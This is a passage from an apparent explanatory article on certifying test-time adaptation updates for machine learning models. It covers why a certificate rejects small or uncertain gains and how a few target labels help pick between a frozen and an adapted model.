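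Smaller gains are harder to certify. The certificate rejected an update that would have lowered the error by 9.8 points, because its bound was 3.8 points above zero. It rejected every update on Covertype, a set of forest records. This avoided increases in error of up to 2.75 points, but also missed some gains of less than a point that a direct check with 10,000 target labels could find.

The certificate is not yet useful for deep vision networks. Its sharpest version requires the models to behave uniformly within each of a small number of input types. Ariq and colleagues grouped image features into 32 types, but an adapted network can still give different answers to two images of the same type, and corruption can change how features relate to labels within a type. The allowance for such differences averaged 45.9 points, so only a very large improvement could have passed. The procedure rejected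 every Tent update on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, whether or not it helped. They present these results as a diagnostic because the conditions of their theorems do not hold in these experiments.

### What a small labelled sample adds

An operator can use labels to distinguish situations that look the same in unlabelled data. In the three-input example, the frozen and adapted models disagree on 70% of inputs. When they disagree, the adapted model is right 72% of the time in situation A and 27% of the time in situation B. If the operator labels 11 randomly chosen inputs on which the models disagree and picks the model that is right on more of them, that will be the better model about 95% of the time.

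Labelling only the inputs on which the two models disagree saves effort because both models make the same errors on the rest. Ariq and colleagues tested this for an update that affected only 1% of inputs. They cut the uncertainty from 58 to 3 points by labelling 2,000 of the affected inputs, but had to screen about 200,000 unlabelled inputs to find enough of them.

Measuring small differences in accuracy still takes many labels. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of images and one is more accurate by one point, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 4,000 randomly chosen labels, or 400 if the operator can label only the images in that 10%. With 100 random labels, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is about 5 points, which is small enough to reject a collapsed model. In most of the tests by Cygert and colleagues, 100 labels were also enough to choose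 settings within a point of the best, though EATA on ImageNet-C fell 3.7 points short.

With a regular supply of labels, the error alarm would also no longer need the doubtful condition. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the labelled version of the alarm, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. This version bounds the average target error directly from labelled cases. The margin narrows faster when the error is steady from batch to batch.

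The labelled images have to come from the current stream, and each candidate has to process that stream in its real order and at the planned batch size. When Jhawar and Wang reduced the batch size from 200 to 20 in a subset of their CIFAR-100-C tests, the best action changed in half the cases.
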